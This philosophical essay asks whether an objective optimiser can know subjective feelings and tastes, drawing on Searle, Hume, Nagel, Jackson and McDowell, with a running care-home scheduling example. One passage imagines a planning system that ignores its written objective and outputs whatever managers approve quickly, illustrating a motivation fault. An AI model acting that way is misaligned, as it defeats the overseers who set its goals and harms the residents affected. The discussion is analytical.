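# Subjective values and objective optimisers: two senses of "subjective", and whether the difficulty is modelling, weighting or motivation

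## What do people mean when they call a value subjective?

People often argue that a machine optimising for objective outcomes must miss feelings and taste, because these are subjective. The argument sounds right because computers work on numbers, and nobody can measure grief or the quality of a joke with an instrument. People also disagree about taste in a way they do not disagree about weights and distances, so there seems to be no correct answer for a machine to compute.

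Very different people make the argument. Tornielli (2025), in *AI*, a comment in the Vatican newspaper *L'Osservatore Romano*, described AI as a machine that "remains confined to the logical-mathematical sphere" and cannot replicate moral discernment. In The Star's *Is taste the one thing AI can’t replace?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article about programmers who fear for their jobs, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, is pleased whenever technologists turn to empathy and feeling, which he describes as "hard to measure and subjective". His remark links being hard to measure with being a matter of feeling, but things often have one property without the other. The number of cod in the North Sea is hard to measure and has nothing to do with feelings. A toothache is a feeling, but dentists can usually establish without difficulty that a patient has one.

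Adam Mastroianni gives a fuller version in *Infinite midwit*, an essay in the newsletter Experimental History. He says that problems with verifiable solutions, such as finding the cube root of 38,126, call for "objective intelligence". Others, such as how to live a good life, call for "subjective intelligence", which he thinks AI lacks entirely. At one point his reason is that nobody can verify an answer. Elsewhere it is that the machine has never felt anything, so it can read the cookbook but not taste the meal. Later he argues that nobody can put a number on what is wrong with a machine's prose, and "you can't minimize what you can't measure". These are separate complaints, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

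### Things and claims

The tool for separating them is a distinction between two senses of "subjective" drawn by John Searle, an American philosopher who argued against the idea that computers have minds. Semafor's *‘Chinese room’ philosopher John Searle dies* (2025) describes his best-known thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a book of instructions, without understanding the messages. Searle thought computers were in the same position. He drew the distinction in a separate dispute, with neuroscientists who told him there could be no science of consciousness because science is objective and consciousness is subjective.

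Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, distinguished two senses of "subjective", one concerning existence and the other concerning knowledge. Pains, tickles and itches are *ontologically subjective* ("ontological" means concerning existence) because they exist only while a conscious subject experiences them. Mountains, molecules and tectonic plates exist whether or not anyone is conscious, which makes them *ontologically objective*.

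The *epistemic* sense concerns knowledge. Searle illustrated it with two claims about Bill Clinton, then the American president. "Bill Clinton weighs 210 pounds" is epistemically objective because investigators can settle it whatever they feel about him. "Bill Clinton is a good president" is epistemically subjective because they cannot settle it independently of their feelings. Two people might agree about every law Clinton signed and every job created during his presidency, and still disagree about whether he was a good president because they want different things from a president.

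Searle (1995), in *The Construction of Social Reality*, says that "subjective" and "objective" are predicates of entities in the ontological sense and of judgments in the epistemic sense. He restated the distinction in many works from 1992 on, beginning with *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. The ontological half is somewhat older. Natsoulas (1991), in *Ontological subjectivity*, was already discussing it in Searle's writings of the 1980s, and Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, identified "subjective ontology" as what made consciousness special for Searle. The distinction hardly changed over the years, though Searle varied his examples. He replaced Rembrandt and Rubens with Van Gogh and Gauguin in *Theory of Mind and Darwin’s Legacy* (Searle, 2014), and *Searle vs Lawson*, his attack on relativism about truth, contrasts the claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606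 with the claim that he was the greatest painter who ever lived.

What makes it useful is that the two senses cut across each other. The 1995 book has an example each way. "Mt. Everest is more beautiful than Mt. Whitney" is an epistemically subjective claim about things that exist unfelt. "I now have a pain in my lower back" is an epistemically objective claim about something that exists only as felt. Crossing the senses gives four kinds of statement:

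| | Epistemically objective: people can settle the claim whatever their attitudes | Epistemically subjective: the claim turns on the judge's attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| **About something ontologically objective** | "The mountain is 4,000 metres high" | "The mountain is majestic" |
| **About something ontologically subjective** | "Ana's back hurt this morning" | "Ana's grief is excessive" |

The bottom row matters most for the argument about machines. Only Ana felt the pain in her back, but whether she felt it is not a matter of opinion, and it remains true that she did even if a nurse thinks she complains too much. By contrast, suppose her husband died two years ago and she still cries every day. Her daughter and her doctor may agree on those facts, and even on how her grief feels to her, but still disagree about whether it is too much. People who say that feelings are subjective are usually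 right that feelings belong in the bottom row. But the claim that there is nothing to get right about feelings is about the column, and Searle called inferring the second from the first a fallacy of ambiguity.

The same distinction applies to taste. In *Searle's concept of ontological subjectivity*, a philosophical blog post, jdowd (2011) uses the claim "Asparagus is tasty", whose truth is relative to people's tastes. The truth of "Ana likes asparagus" is not relative to anything. Emily Segal, a brand consultant quoted in The Star, calls taste "by definition relational and relative", which is right about the claim that asparagus is tasty but wrong about the claim that Ana likes it.

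People often move between the verdict and the report without noticing. Prewitt (2024), in *Will AI Improve Exponentially At Value Judgments?*, gives the example of asking whether *Oppenheimer* is a great film. No mechanical test will answer that, so people ask something testable instead, such as whether most moviegoers said it was great. Prewitt objects that this subtly changes the question, and he is right, because it replaces a claim in the right-hand column with one in the left. He thinks it is obviously possible to build AI systems that predict how humans will answer such questions, but he doubts whether any test could show that a machine judges art *well*.

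A *felt value* is something that matters to a person through how it feels or appeals to them, such as comfort, grief, beauty or humour. Questions about which felt values a person has, and how strongly, belong in the left-hand column, while whether the person is right to have them usually belongs in the right-hand column.

The word "usually" is needed because the columns have no sharp border. Searle says that the epistemic contrast is a matter of degree, and some claims fall in between. "This porridge is too salty", for example, is close to a plain fact once there is enough salt in it. A word of praise or blame doesn't settle whether a claim is epistemically subjective. Searle's examples include "Earthquakes are bad for real estate values", which estate agents can check, and "The moon is beautiful tonight", which can't be checked in the same way. He calls both badness for property prices and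 beauty *observer-relative*, meaning that they exist only in relation to people's attitudes, just as a stone is a paperweight only in relation to those attitudes. A feature can therefore depend on people's attitudes and still be something anyone can check.

### Three meanings of "objective"

The other half of the argument, that machines optimise for objective outcomes, is also ambiguous. "Objective" can mean impartial, as when people praise a referee, but an impartial decision can still take feelings into account. For example, a triage nurse is impartial if she treats whoever is in the worst pain first, without favouring friends.

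"Objective" can also mean measurable. Prewitt describes scientifically minded people as using the word in roughly this way, calling a question objective when a mechanical, human-independent test can answer it, such as counting the marbles in a jar. This is close to epistemically objective, but not the same. Whether Ana dreamed of her husband on a particular night ten years ago does not depend on anyone's attitude, but no instrument can now measure it. Calculating a film's average rating to one decimal place leaves its greatness as open to dispute as before.

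Mastroianni's account of his doctoral training shows how easy it is to confuse these meanings. He learned what makes a good research idea by boring his adviser. The worst ideas bored the adviser immediately, half-decent ones took a few hours, and the best have not bored him yet. Mastroianni insists in the Experimental History essay that there was nothing objective about the adviser's judgment, since "you can't put a number on it", but those times form a rough scale, measured in hours. The scale measures the adviser's boredom, which was a fact about him, but not whether the ideas deserved it.

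Finally, "objective" can be a noun meaning a goal, as in the engineering term *objective function*. The noun doesn't imply that the goal is impartial or free of feeling, so someone's objective may be to make their grandmother laugh.

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses actions by how highly their expected results score on some measure, called the objective function. For each route, a satellite navigation system estimates the possible outcomes and their likelihoods, scores each one by travel time, and averages the scores, weighted by likelihood. If the motorway takes 30 minutes on four days out of five and 70 minutes on the fifth, its expected time is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 38 minutes, so the system recommends it over a back road that always takes 40 minutes.

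The score in this procedure need not be in minutes. A designer who could estimate carsickness could score routes by that, using the same arithmetic. One well-known complaint about optimisation is nearly the opposite of the popular one. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas criticises an "optimizing mindset" among computer scientists and economists for leading them to concentrate on maximising the fulfilment of human *preferences*. He wants more attention to the plurality of values and to the procedures by which people reach decisions. Whether or not he is right, the approach he criticises already centres on what people want.

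### Waking at six

Suppose a care home with forty residents uses a planning system to set its timetable. The managers want fewer falls and lower costs. Residents tend to fall when they get up unaided, so the system evaluates a plan in which staff wake everyone at six, when the night and day shifts overlap and there are enough carers to walk each person to the bathroom. Thirty of the residents hate being woken at six.

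The managers have told the system to minimise the monthly staffing cost plus £5,000 for each expected fall. (Minimising a cost is the same task as maximising a score.) With invented but not absurd figures, the six o'clock plan costs £40,000 in staffing and leads to three expected falls, totalling £55,000. Letting people sleep costs £42,000 and leads to four, totalling £62,000. The system picks six o'clock, and the total it minimises doesn't include how much the residents hate that plan.

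Suppose the managers now add a charge of *v* pounds for every unwelcome waking. Thirty residents over thirty days makes 900 wakings, so the six o'clock plan totals 55,000 + 900*v* pounds, while the other stays at 62,000. Letting residents sleep in has the lower total once *v* exceeds about £7.78.

The figure of 900 comes from *modelling*, which means representing and predicting who feels or likes what, when and how strongly. The model is crude because it treats every waking as equally bad, though Ana, who has slept poorly since her husband died, may mind far more than her neighbour does. Still, its claims about residents could turn out true or false. The Star reports that Spiegel describes taste in product design as anticipating what people wanted. By that account taste is largely a modelling skill, and the article's answer to whether AI can do it is "Maybe".

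Setting the charge *v* is a matter of *weighting*, which means deciding how much each feeling counts against other feelings and other goods, and writing that into the objective function. The £5,000 for a fall is also a weight, though it looks more like a fact because it is stated in pounds and tied to a physical injury such as a hip fracture. A manager could know exactly how much Ana hates six o'clock and still not know how many such mornings it is worth inflicting to prevent one fall.

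*Motivation* is what actually drives the system's choices, which may differ from what it has learned people want. Suppose the managers set *v* at £20, so that the six o'clock plan now totals £73,000 and should lose easily, but the system still produces it. Perhaps the developers trained it on old timetables that earlier managers had approved, and it learned to produce whatever managers sign quickly. The system predicts the residents' distress correctly and the written objective counts that distress, but something other than that objective drives its choices.

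If the managers leave a feeling out of the objective they write, that is a weighting fault, even when the system can predict the feeling perfectly. It is a motivation fault if the system pursues something other than the written objective. In *What the Machine Can't Taste*, an essay about working with AI coding tools, Okafor describes giving a model a design rule, "Use the rounded card", which stood in for a larger wish to "make it feel as though someone cared". The model, he says, "optimises the thing you wrote down". By this test that is a weighting fault, though it may look like indifference, because the model followed the instruction and the instruction left out what Okafor wanted.

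Stand-ins like this make faults harder to classify. Suppose the managers try to capture distress by penalising the system for each *complaint*. Residents with advanced dementia seldom file complaints, so the system has staff wake them first. This is still a weighting fault, because the written objective gave no weight to distress that doesn't lead to a complaint. If the managers had written "distress" and the system had minimised complaints anyway, it would be a motivation fault. The residents would be affected the same way in both cases, but the managers can fix the weighting fault by rewriting the objective, whereas rewriting it does little good if the system was never following it.

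## Does it follow that an objective system cannot know what people feel?

Written out in steps, the popular argument about machines and feelings goes like this:

1. What people feel and like is subjective.
2. Where something is subjective, there is no fact for anyone to know.
3. A system that optimises for objective outcomes can know only facts.
4. Therefore such a system cannot know what people feel and like.

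The conclusion follows if "subjective" means the same thing in premises 1 and 2. But no single meaning makes both of them true.

If "subjective" means ontologically subjective, premise 1 is true of feelings, because they exist only while someone feels them. But premise 2 then means that there are no facts about anything that exists only while someone experiences it. That is false, because it is a fact that Ana's back hurt this morning.

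If "subjective" means epistemically subjective, the answer depends on the attitudes of whoever is judging. Premise 2 then becomes plausible, since there may be no fact about whether Ana's grief is excessive. But premise 1 now means that nobody can settle what Ana feels independently of their own attitudes. A nurse who finds Ana tiresome can still learn that her back hurts. The argument persuades people because they read premise 1 in the ontological sense and premise 2 in the epistemic sense, and don't notice the change.

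Premise 1 is even weaker for likings. Ana likes asparagus even when she is asleep and experiencing nothing, so her liking seems to be at least partly a disposition, a tendency to enjoy asparagus when she eats it. There are plenty of facts about dispositions, such as the fact that a wine glass is fragile before anybody drops it.

### The argument against a science of consciousness

Searle drew his distinction to answer a similar argument, that there can be no science of consciousness because science is objective. *How to study consciousness scientifically* (Searle, 1998) lists that argument among nine views that he thought were holding up brain research.

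He replied that science has to be objective only in the epistemic sense. Hydrogen atoms have one electron, whatever a chemist feels about hydrogen. That requirement applies to how scientists settle questions and does not limit what the questions can be about.

Searle, in *The Problem of Consciousness*, calls the mistake a "pun" on objectivity. He suggests it arose because physics and chemistry typically study things that exist whether or not anyone experiences them, and people mistook this feature of the usual subject matter for a requirement of the scientific method. The popular argument makes the same mistake about an optimiser instead of a scientist. The care home's planning system only does arithmetic, but that arithmetic can include how many residents hate being woken at six.

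Searle cited as evidence neurology textbooks, which discuss at length what causes pain and anxiety and how to treat them. Anyone who claims that objective knowledge of feelings is impossible has to explain away every apparent example of it, including this large body of work.

In Harnad and Searle's exchange of letters, *What Is Consciousness?* (2005), Harnad agreed that brain science had so far studied only the correlates of consciousness, meaning where and when something happens in the brain while a person feels something. It had not explained how the brain activity causes the feeling. But a doctor can find out that Ana's back hurts and that ibuprofen helps without that explanation, just as people have long been able to tell that someone else has toothache.

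Another of the nine views was that consciousness is unobservable. Searle answered that nobody can observe electrons or the Big Bang either, and scientists study both. The comparison is only partly right, because Ana is better placed than her doctor to detect the pain in her back, and no one has that kind of advantage in detecting an electron. The doctor depends heavily on what she says about the pain.

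### Turning a taste into a fact

Taste needs a further step, because "Asparagus is tasty" is epistemically subjective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, explained the step in a 2008 blog post, *2-Place and 1-Place Words*. In his example, an artist named Fred paints magazine covers on which bug-eyed monsters carry off human women. Fred assumes that any sensible monster would prefer the women, because they have soft skin and monsters have slimy scales.

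Yudkowsky argues that Fred treats a function with two inputs as if it had one. How sexy something is depends on both who is looking and what they are looking at. Fred leaves out the person looking, so he mistakes his own response for a property of the woman.

The same applies to asparagus. Let *T*(judge, food) be how much a judge enjoys a food, from 0 to 10. Suppose *T*(Ana, asparagus) is 8 and *T*(Ben, asparagus) is 2. Someone who asks whether asparagus is tasty has named a food but not a judge, so the function can't return an answer. We can solve this by filling in the judge first, which programmers call *currying*. For example, fixing one of the two numbers in addition at 2 gives a rule for adding 2 to any number. Likewise, fixing the judge as Ana gives a rule that assigns a score to each food. Ben can agree that this rule gives asparagus an 8 even though he dislikes it himself.

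Yudkowsky gives Fred's rule a serial number, 20934, to show that one can state it without mentioning Fred. Rule 20934 scores a woman at 5, and the monster's rule, number 72546, scores her at 0.01. Anyone who has the two rules can check these scores by calculation. The fact that Fred's attractions follow rule 20934 is of a different kind, because someone has to study Fred to discover it.

Nearly all the work in modelling taste is of this second kind. A system that plans menus has to estimate Ana's rule from what she has eaten, left on her plate and said. Her enjoyment may also depend on how hungry she is, or on whether the cook used her husband's recipe. The function can take these as extra inputs, but each one leaves less evidence about any particular combination. Ana may have eaten asparagus fifty times, but only twice from that recipe since her husband died.

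### What the conversion leaves out

"Asparagus is tasty" and "Ana likes asparagus" do not mean the same thing. Ana and Ben disagree if she says that asparagus is tasty and he says that it isn't, but not if she says that she likes it and he says that he doesn't. So turning the claim about asparagus into a claim about Ana loses the verdict that asparagus is tasty.

For most practical purposes the loss doesn't matter. A cook planning lunch needs to know how many residents will enjoy asparagus, and can leave open whether it is really tasty. A judge awarding a fiction prize can't leave open which novel is really best, because her job is to decide that. Philosophers disagree about what such a verdict adds to the facts about who likes what, and so about what a system with all those facts would be missing.

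A relativist about taste thinks that the verdict is true or false only by some standard. "Asparagus is tasty" is true by Ana's standard and false by Ben's, so they can contradict each other without either being mistaken. A system that knew both standards, and how asparagus fares by each, would have nothing more to learn about whether asparagus is tasty. It would have to adopt somebody's standard before giving a verdict, but so would a person.

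An expressivist thinks that someone who calls asparagus tasty isn't describing anything but voicing a liking, as they would by saying "mmm", which is neither true nor false. Here too the system has all the knowledge there is to have. But if the system has no likings, it has none to voice, and its statement that asparagus is tasty is like a recording of someone saying "mmm". An expressivist can therefore share the popular suspicion that a machine doesn't mean what it says about food, while accepting that the machine may know exactly what everyone at the table feels.

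The Scottish philosopher David Hume proposed a standard by which verdicts can be correct or mistaken. In "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757, reproduced by Hume Texts Online), he looks for "a rule, by which the various sentiments of men may be reconciled". He argues that some people are better judges than others because they have a delicate taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense. Where such people agree, their joint verdict is the standard.

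Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the drinkers empty the barrel, they find an old key at the bottom with a leather thong tied to it.

On Hume's view, the verdict lost in the conversion is a further fact about people. *The Chief Business of the True Judges* argues that Hume identifies two standards, and that true judges' main role is to supply one of them. The other is the general rules of art, which Hume thought critics draw from what has pleased people across many ages and countries. A system could in principle estimate either standard, but it would have to study different people from a system estimating popularity, because a film's average rating counts someone who has seen five films as much as someone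 who has seen five thousand.

The difficulty is in choosing the judges. The key in the barrel confirmed that the two men had delicate palates without anyone deciding whether the wine was good. Good sense is harder to confirm, because two readers who disagree about a novel may each treat the other's opinion of it as a sign of poor sense. If good judges are just the people who admire good novels, the standard is circular. So who counts as a good judge may itself be epistemically subjective, and if so, a system can predict the judges' verdict only after somebody has picked the judges. Hume also allowed that some differences are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and no standard makes one of those preferences right.

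Searle was a Humean about beauty, but in a weaker sense. According to *John R. Searle*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a collection of essays about his work, he held that aesthetic properties are those that prompt evaluations based on pleasant or unpleasant experiences. Someone can accept this and still deny that good judges set a standard, as Searle's treatment of Rembrandt and Rubens suggests he did.

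### Objections to the distinction

All of this depends on keeping the two senses of "subjective" apart, and several philosophers have doubted that Searle managed to. Some think he misapplied the word "epistemic". They would call the question of whether Rembrandt was better than Rubens *axiologically* subjective, because it is a question of value. They would keep "epistemically subjective" for the way people know their own feelings, which is direct, private and impossible for anyone else to correct. If a brain scan showed that Ana was comfortable while her back was hurting, the scan would be wrong, so in this sense feelings are epistemically subjective after all.

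Searle's wording makes the objection easy to raise. In 2000 he described scientists as seeking truths that are "equally accessible to any competent observer" and that do not depend on the experimenters' feelings and attitudes. But Hodges's doctoral thesis on Searle quotes him as writing in 1992 that a pain is "not equally accessible to any observer". A fact about Ana's pain therefore meets his condition about attitudes but not the one about access. Searle usually treated privacy as part of ontological subjectivity. In Interalia Magazine's interview *Discussing consciousness*, he calls perceptual experience private "in the sense of being ontologically subjective", and Hodges also takes restricted access to be part of what Searle meant by the term.

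The critics have a point about the label, but the argument about machines still fails under the new one. If "subjective" means privately known, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false, because what Ana knows privately is still a fact. To keep the conclusion, the critics would have to add that nobody else can know that fact. That would rule out nurses, doctors and husbands as well as machines, and people who make the popular argument generally think that a good nurse does know.

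Ana's authority over her own feelings even makes them easier to find out about in one respect, because asking her is a good method. But if nothing can overrule what she sincerely says about her pain, researchers can check a pain scanner only against what people report, and nobody could show that the scanner was more accurate than the reports.

Brukamp, Franken and Zekl, in *Subjectivity as the Mark of the Mental*, make a more radical objection. They deny that the ontological and epistemic categories apply independently to things like experiences, and they regard this inseparability as the core of what makes experiences subjective. The objection has some merit. For Ana's back to hurt is for her to feel it hurting, and it is hard to see how she could feel it without being aware of it. So it seems that she cannot be in pain without knowing it.

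But that connection is between Ana's pain and Ana's awareness. The argument about machines concerns what others can know, and a nurse can believe Ana is in pain when she isn't, or fail to believe it when she is. The connection also doesn't make the truth of the nurse's belief depend on the nurse's attitudes. If Brukamp and colleagues are right, the rows and columns of the table in the previous section are less independent than Searle thought, but "Ana's back hurt this morning" stays in the same cell.

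The blogger jdowd divides ontological subjectivity into two kinds. A pain is subjective because it is *mental*, meaning that it is an experience. The tastiness of asparagus is subjective because it is observer-relative, although it belongs to the asparagus, which is outside anyone's mind. He complains that Searle's statement that a mental state exists "only as experienced" by a subject could be read to mean that "Joseph Dowd is currently feeling pleasure" is true only for Joseph Dowd. He argues that if it is true at all, it is "simply true, period", even if other people can't be certain of it.

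Searle would probably have agreed, since the Notre Dame review describes him as holding that mental facts are ontologically subjective but independent of observers. Still, the division shows more clearly than Searle's two senses do how people can reach the popular conclusion. They notice that asparagus is tasty only relative to someone, and infer that Ana's enjoyment of it is also only relative to someone. That inference fails because her enjoyment, unlike the tastiness, isn't relative to anybody. This objection therefore weakens the popular argument.

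Dennett attacked the ontological half of the distinction. He called "subjective ontology" a metaphysical extravagance, and perhaps incoherent, and his main evidence was one of Searle's thought experiments. Surgeons gradually replace a patient's failing brain with silicon chips. In one outcome that Searle considers possible, the patient's consciousness shrinks to nothing while the body behaves normally. As it shrinks, the patient goes blind but hears their own voice claiming to see a red object. Dennett points out that a second consciousness might have taken over the body and be speaking sincerely. On Searle's view it matters a great deal whether this has happened, but neither brain science nor the patient's own experience could reveal it.

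If Dennett is right about this, Searle was too quick to say that the subjectivity of consciousness causes no trouble for science, because on Searle's picture some facts about feelings would be impossible for anyone to check. Dennett took that as a reason to reject the picture. He thought that an investigator working from the outside could in principle account for everything about someone's consciousness, and he called this kind of investigation *heterophenomenology*. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he again argued that an objective science of consciousness is possible. The popular argument therefore fails if either of them is entirely right, because on Dennett's view feelings are not subjective in any way that puts them out of reach, and on Searle's view the argument equivocates.

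Someone who accepted both Searle's view of what feelings are and Dennett's complaint that this view makes them impossible to check would have a real reason to doubt that a system could know what people feel. But they would have the same reason to doubt that anyone knows what anyone else feels, and few people would doubt that a nurse can know what a patient with a bad back feels.

None of this gives any system knowledge of anything. There is a fact every morning about how Ana's back feels, but the thermostat in her room registers only the temperature. A planning system that receives only staffing rotas and fall reports has hardly any more evidence of how she feels. Whether a system with better evidence could find out depends on what that evidence is, what the system can do with it, and perhaps what kind of thing the system is. A nurse who has had backache may say that she understands Ana's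 pain by comparing it with her own. If such a comparison is necessary, a machine that has never felt anything will not know what Ana feels, but the reason has nothing to do with the two meanings of "subjective".

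## Must a system share a feeling or a taste to know what falls under it?

Two philosophical arguments, if sound, show that a machine without feelings or tastes must fail, however good its evidence. The first is that nobody can know what an experience is like without having had it. The second is that words such as "tactful" and "funny" group things in a way that makes sense only to people with a certain outlook, so anyone without that outlook will eventually misapply them.

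The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the argument about experience famous in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Many bats find their way by shrieking and listening for the echoes, and no human sense works quite like that. We can imagine hanging upside down in an attic all day, but at best we learn what it would be like for *us* to behave like a bat. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, and he doubted that we could find out by studying its brain.

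Nagel thought people can reasonably judge from a bat's body and behaviour that it feels some version of pain, fear and hunger, and that only the particular character of those feelings is beyond them. He also accepted that one person can be right about what another's experience is like, but only if they are similar enough to take up the other's point of view. A planning system is presumably much less like Ana than a bat is.

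In two papers from the 1980s, the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson used a scientist as his example instead of a bat. The scientist, Mary, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts are not physical.

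Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* retells the story with pain. This Mary has congenital insensitivity to pain, so she has never been able to feel bodily pain. She learns every physical fact about pain, works out a cure for her condition, takes it and then burns her hand.

Philosophers who think that all facts are physical have two main replies. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that the burn gives Mary the ability to recognise pain from the inside, remember it and imagine it, but teaches her no new fact. Brian Loar and David Papineau held that she gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, as someone who knows a street from a map might by walking down it. Jackson later rejected his own conclusion.

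They agree that Mary lacked something before the burn, but they disagree about whether it was a fact, an ability or a way of thinking. Whichever it was, a system that has never felt anything lacks it too.

### What Mary knew before the burn

Before she burns her hand, Mary knows who is in pain. If Ana is one of the people she studies, Mary knows that Ana's back hurt this morning, that it hurt more than yesterday and that ibuprofen will help. Jackson's argument depends on this. If Mary couldn't tell who was in pain, she would be missing ordinary facts that any doctor can find out, and her surprise at the burn would not be evidence of facts beyond physics.

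Knowing what pain is like is different from knowing who is in pain, when and how badly. The care home's planning system has to predict which mornings Ana's back will hurt, so that staff can move her bath to another day. It can do that without knowing what backache is like, just as a deaf piano tuner can use an electronic meter to find out that a string is flat.

"How badly" is the hardest part to separate. Mary can know that Ana rates today's pain at 7 out of 10 and yesterday's at 5, and that people at 7 usually stop talking and leave their food. That is enough to rank the two mornings. But if the managers ask how many unwelcome wakings are as bad as one morning at 7, Mary may feel that she can't answer properly until she has had such a morning herself. This is a difficulty with weighting, and the managers may have it too, even though they have all had backache.

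Mørch argues that experience helps with prediction. In her example, Maya has never felt pain and, unlike Mary, has never learned that people avoid it. Then she steps on a nail. Mørch thinks Maya can now predict, without watching anyone, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some further reason not to.

If Mørch is right, experience lets Maya make a prediction without collecting evidence, but Mary had already made the same prediction from the evidence. Experience can also mislead. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain that they have no inclination to avoid, and someone who judged them by her own experience of pain would wrongly expect them to avoid it.

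The shortcut is most useful when there is little evidence. A nurse who has lost a parent may foresee that Ana, a widow, will dread her wedding anniversary, even with no record of how Ana copes with it. A system without such a memory has to rely on what it has learned about other widows.

People with congenital insensitivity to pain are the nearest thing to a real Mary. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared how they and other people judge someone else's pain. The patients rated painful situations described in words much as other people did, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of injuries that showed no one's reaction, their ratings were lower and more variable.

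A brain-imaging study followed in 2009. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the sight of someone else's pain activated the same two brain regions in patients and in other people. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that higher scores on an empathy questionnaire went with more activity in regions involved in taking another person's perspective, but only among the patients. Nicolas Danziger, who led the study, and his colleagues suggested that the patients were using perspective-taking to make up for a sensation they could not simulate.

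Never having felt pain therefore seems to matter little when the sufferer's face or words are available, and more when they are not. But the patients are only a partial guide to machines, because they have all been frightened and sad and may have used those feelings to understand pain.

### Judging what one has not tried

The British philosopher Richard Wollheim made a similar claim about taste, which he called the *acquaintance principle*, in the second edition of *Art and Its Objects* (1980). He held that a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that one person can hardly ever pass such a judgement on to another. Immanuel Kant had come close to this in 1790 when he said that if a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, a hundred people praising it will not make him judge that it is.

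Ordinary speech gives the principle some support. "The asparagus is delicious, but I haven't tried it" sounds wrong, while "Ana loves the asparagus, but I haven't tried it" sounds fine. It seems that speakers must have tried the asparagus to call it delicious, but not to report that Ana loves it.

Philosophers disagree about why the first sentence sounds wrong. Optimists about aesthetic testimony think that people can learn that something is beautiful by being told. If a friend with good taste tells Ben that a film is beautiful, he may buy a ticket, which would be hard to explain if he had learned nothing. Aaron Meskin, an optimist, thinks people are cautious about such testimony because snobbery and fashion make what others say about art unreliable. Robert Hopkins, who defends pessimism, distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, Ben can't get the knowledge from his friend at all. In the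 second, he can get it, but a rule of our practice forbids him to adopt the verdict as his own until he has seen the film.

On any of these views, Ben can learn from his friend that the friend enjoyed the film. So Wollheim's principle does not prevent a system from planning lunches or recommending films, but it is an obstacle to a machine that judges a fiction prize if the machine experiences nothing as it reads the novels. On Hopkins's second form of pessimism, such a machine might know which novel was best but would still not be entitled to say so on its own account.

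### Does Mary learn that pain is bad?

Mary may also have lacked knowledge of a value. Kahane (2010), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains *normative* knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or what one should do. As Mørch describes his view, the person learns why pain is bad and why it is wrong to inflict it. If Kahane is right, a system without feelings does not know part of the reason for preventing backache, which is a worse gap than not knowing what backache is like.

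But Mary could have learned *that* pain is bad from other people, just as a driver can learn from an engineer that a bridge is unsafe. On Kahane's view, they could not have given her an understanding of why it is bad. Mørch adds that once Mary has felt the burn, she also understands why people do in fact avoid pain. Mørch thinks Mary won't then ask why something that feels like *this* makes people avoid it.

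Whether Mary had anything to learn about pain's badness depends on what makes pain bad. Some philosophers think that pain is bad simply because people dislike it, and that a pain nobody disliked would not be bad in itself. If they are right, Mary could have fully understood pain's badness before the burn, because she already knew how much people dislike pain. Kahane (2009), in *Pain, dislike and experience*, argues that pain is bad because of how it feels, even if people might not have disliked that feeling. If he is right, the burn taught her something about pain's badness.

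Either way, knowing that pain is bad does not settle how much weight to give it. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, a 2024 paper on measuring pain, notes that one can argue that the presence of pain does not in itself imply any particular action. Whether a system must feel something to *care* about pain is a separate question.

### Carrying "tactful" to a new case

The argument about words comes from John McDowell's paper "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). McDowell was attacking non-cognitivists, who hold, like the expressivists about taste, that someone who calls an act kind is voicing an attitude. As McDowell understood them, they think that using a word like "kind" requires noticing some neutral feature of the act and, separately, having an attitude towards it. A neutral feature is one that people can describe without evaluative words.

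If the neutral part of a thick concept can be separated from the evaluation, an outsider should be able to learn the neutral part alone. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, quotes McDowell's test of this. The outsider watches a community use one of its words of praise and tries to predict which new acts its members will apply it to, "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". McDowell doubted that an outsider could always do this.

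Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses "tactful" to illustrate the simplest analysis of the kind McDowell opposed. On this analysis, an act is tactful if and only if it is *T*, and is good because it is *T*, where *T* is some neutral feature. So the outsider has to find out what *T* is.

Suppose she tries to do this at Ana's care home. She records in neutral terms what the staff do, and notes which acts they call tactful.

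- On Monday Ana comes to breakfast with red eyes, and a carer chats to her about the weather. The staff call this tactful. The outsider guesses that *T* is "not mentioning something embarrassing".
- On Tuesday Ben's trousers are undone. One carer says nothing, and another tells him quietly. The staff call the second carer tactful. The outsider revises *T* to "mentioning something embarrassing, quietly, if the person can put it right, and otherwise not mentioning it".
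- Wednesday is the anniversary of the death of Ana's husband. She can't put that right, so the outsider expects silence to be tactful. Most of the carers do keep off the subject. One of them uses his name and asks what he was like, and the staff call her tactful and the others clumsy.

The outsider can add a clause about anniversaries. But on another anniversary, or with another widow, the same question might be a blunder.

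Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) gives a similar example with the word "kind". Refusing chocolate to a child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but it can be kind if her teeth are at risk, and sharing the chocolate anyway can be kinder if someone has just hurt her feelings. Kirchin suggests that such changes could go on indefinitely, so that kindness *outruns* any neutral description of the acts people have called kind so far. The thesis that there is no neutral feature to find is called *shapelessness*, a label from McDowell's opponent Simon Blackburn.

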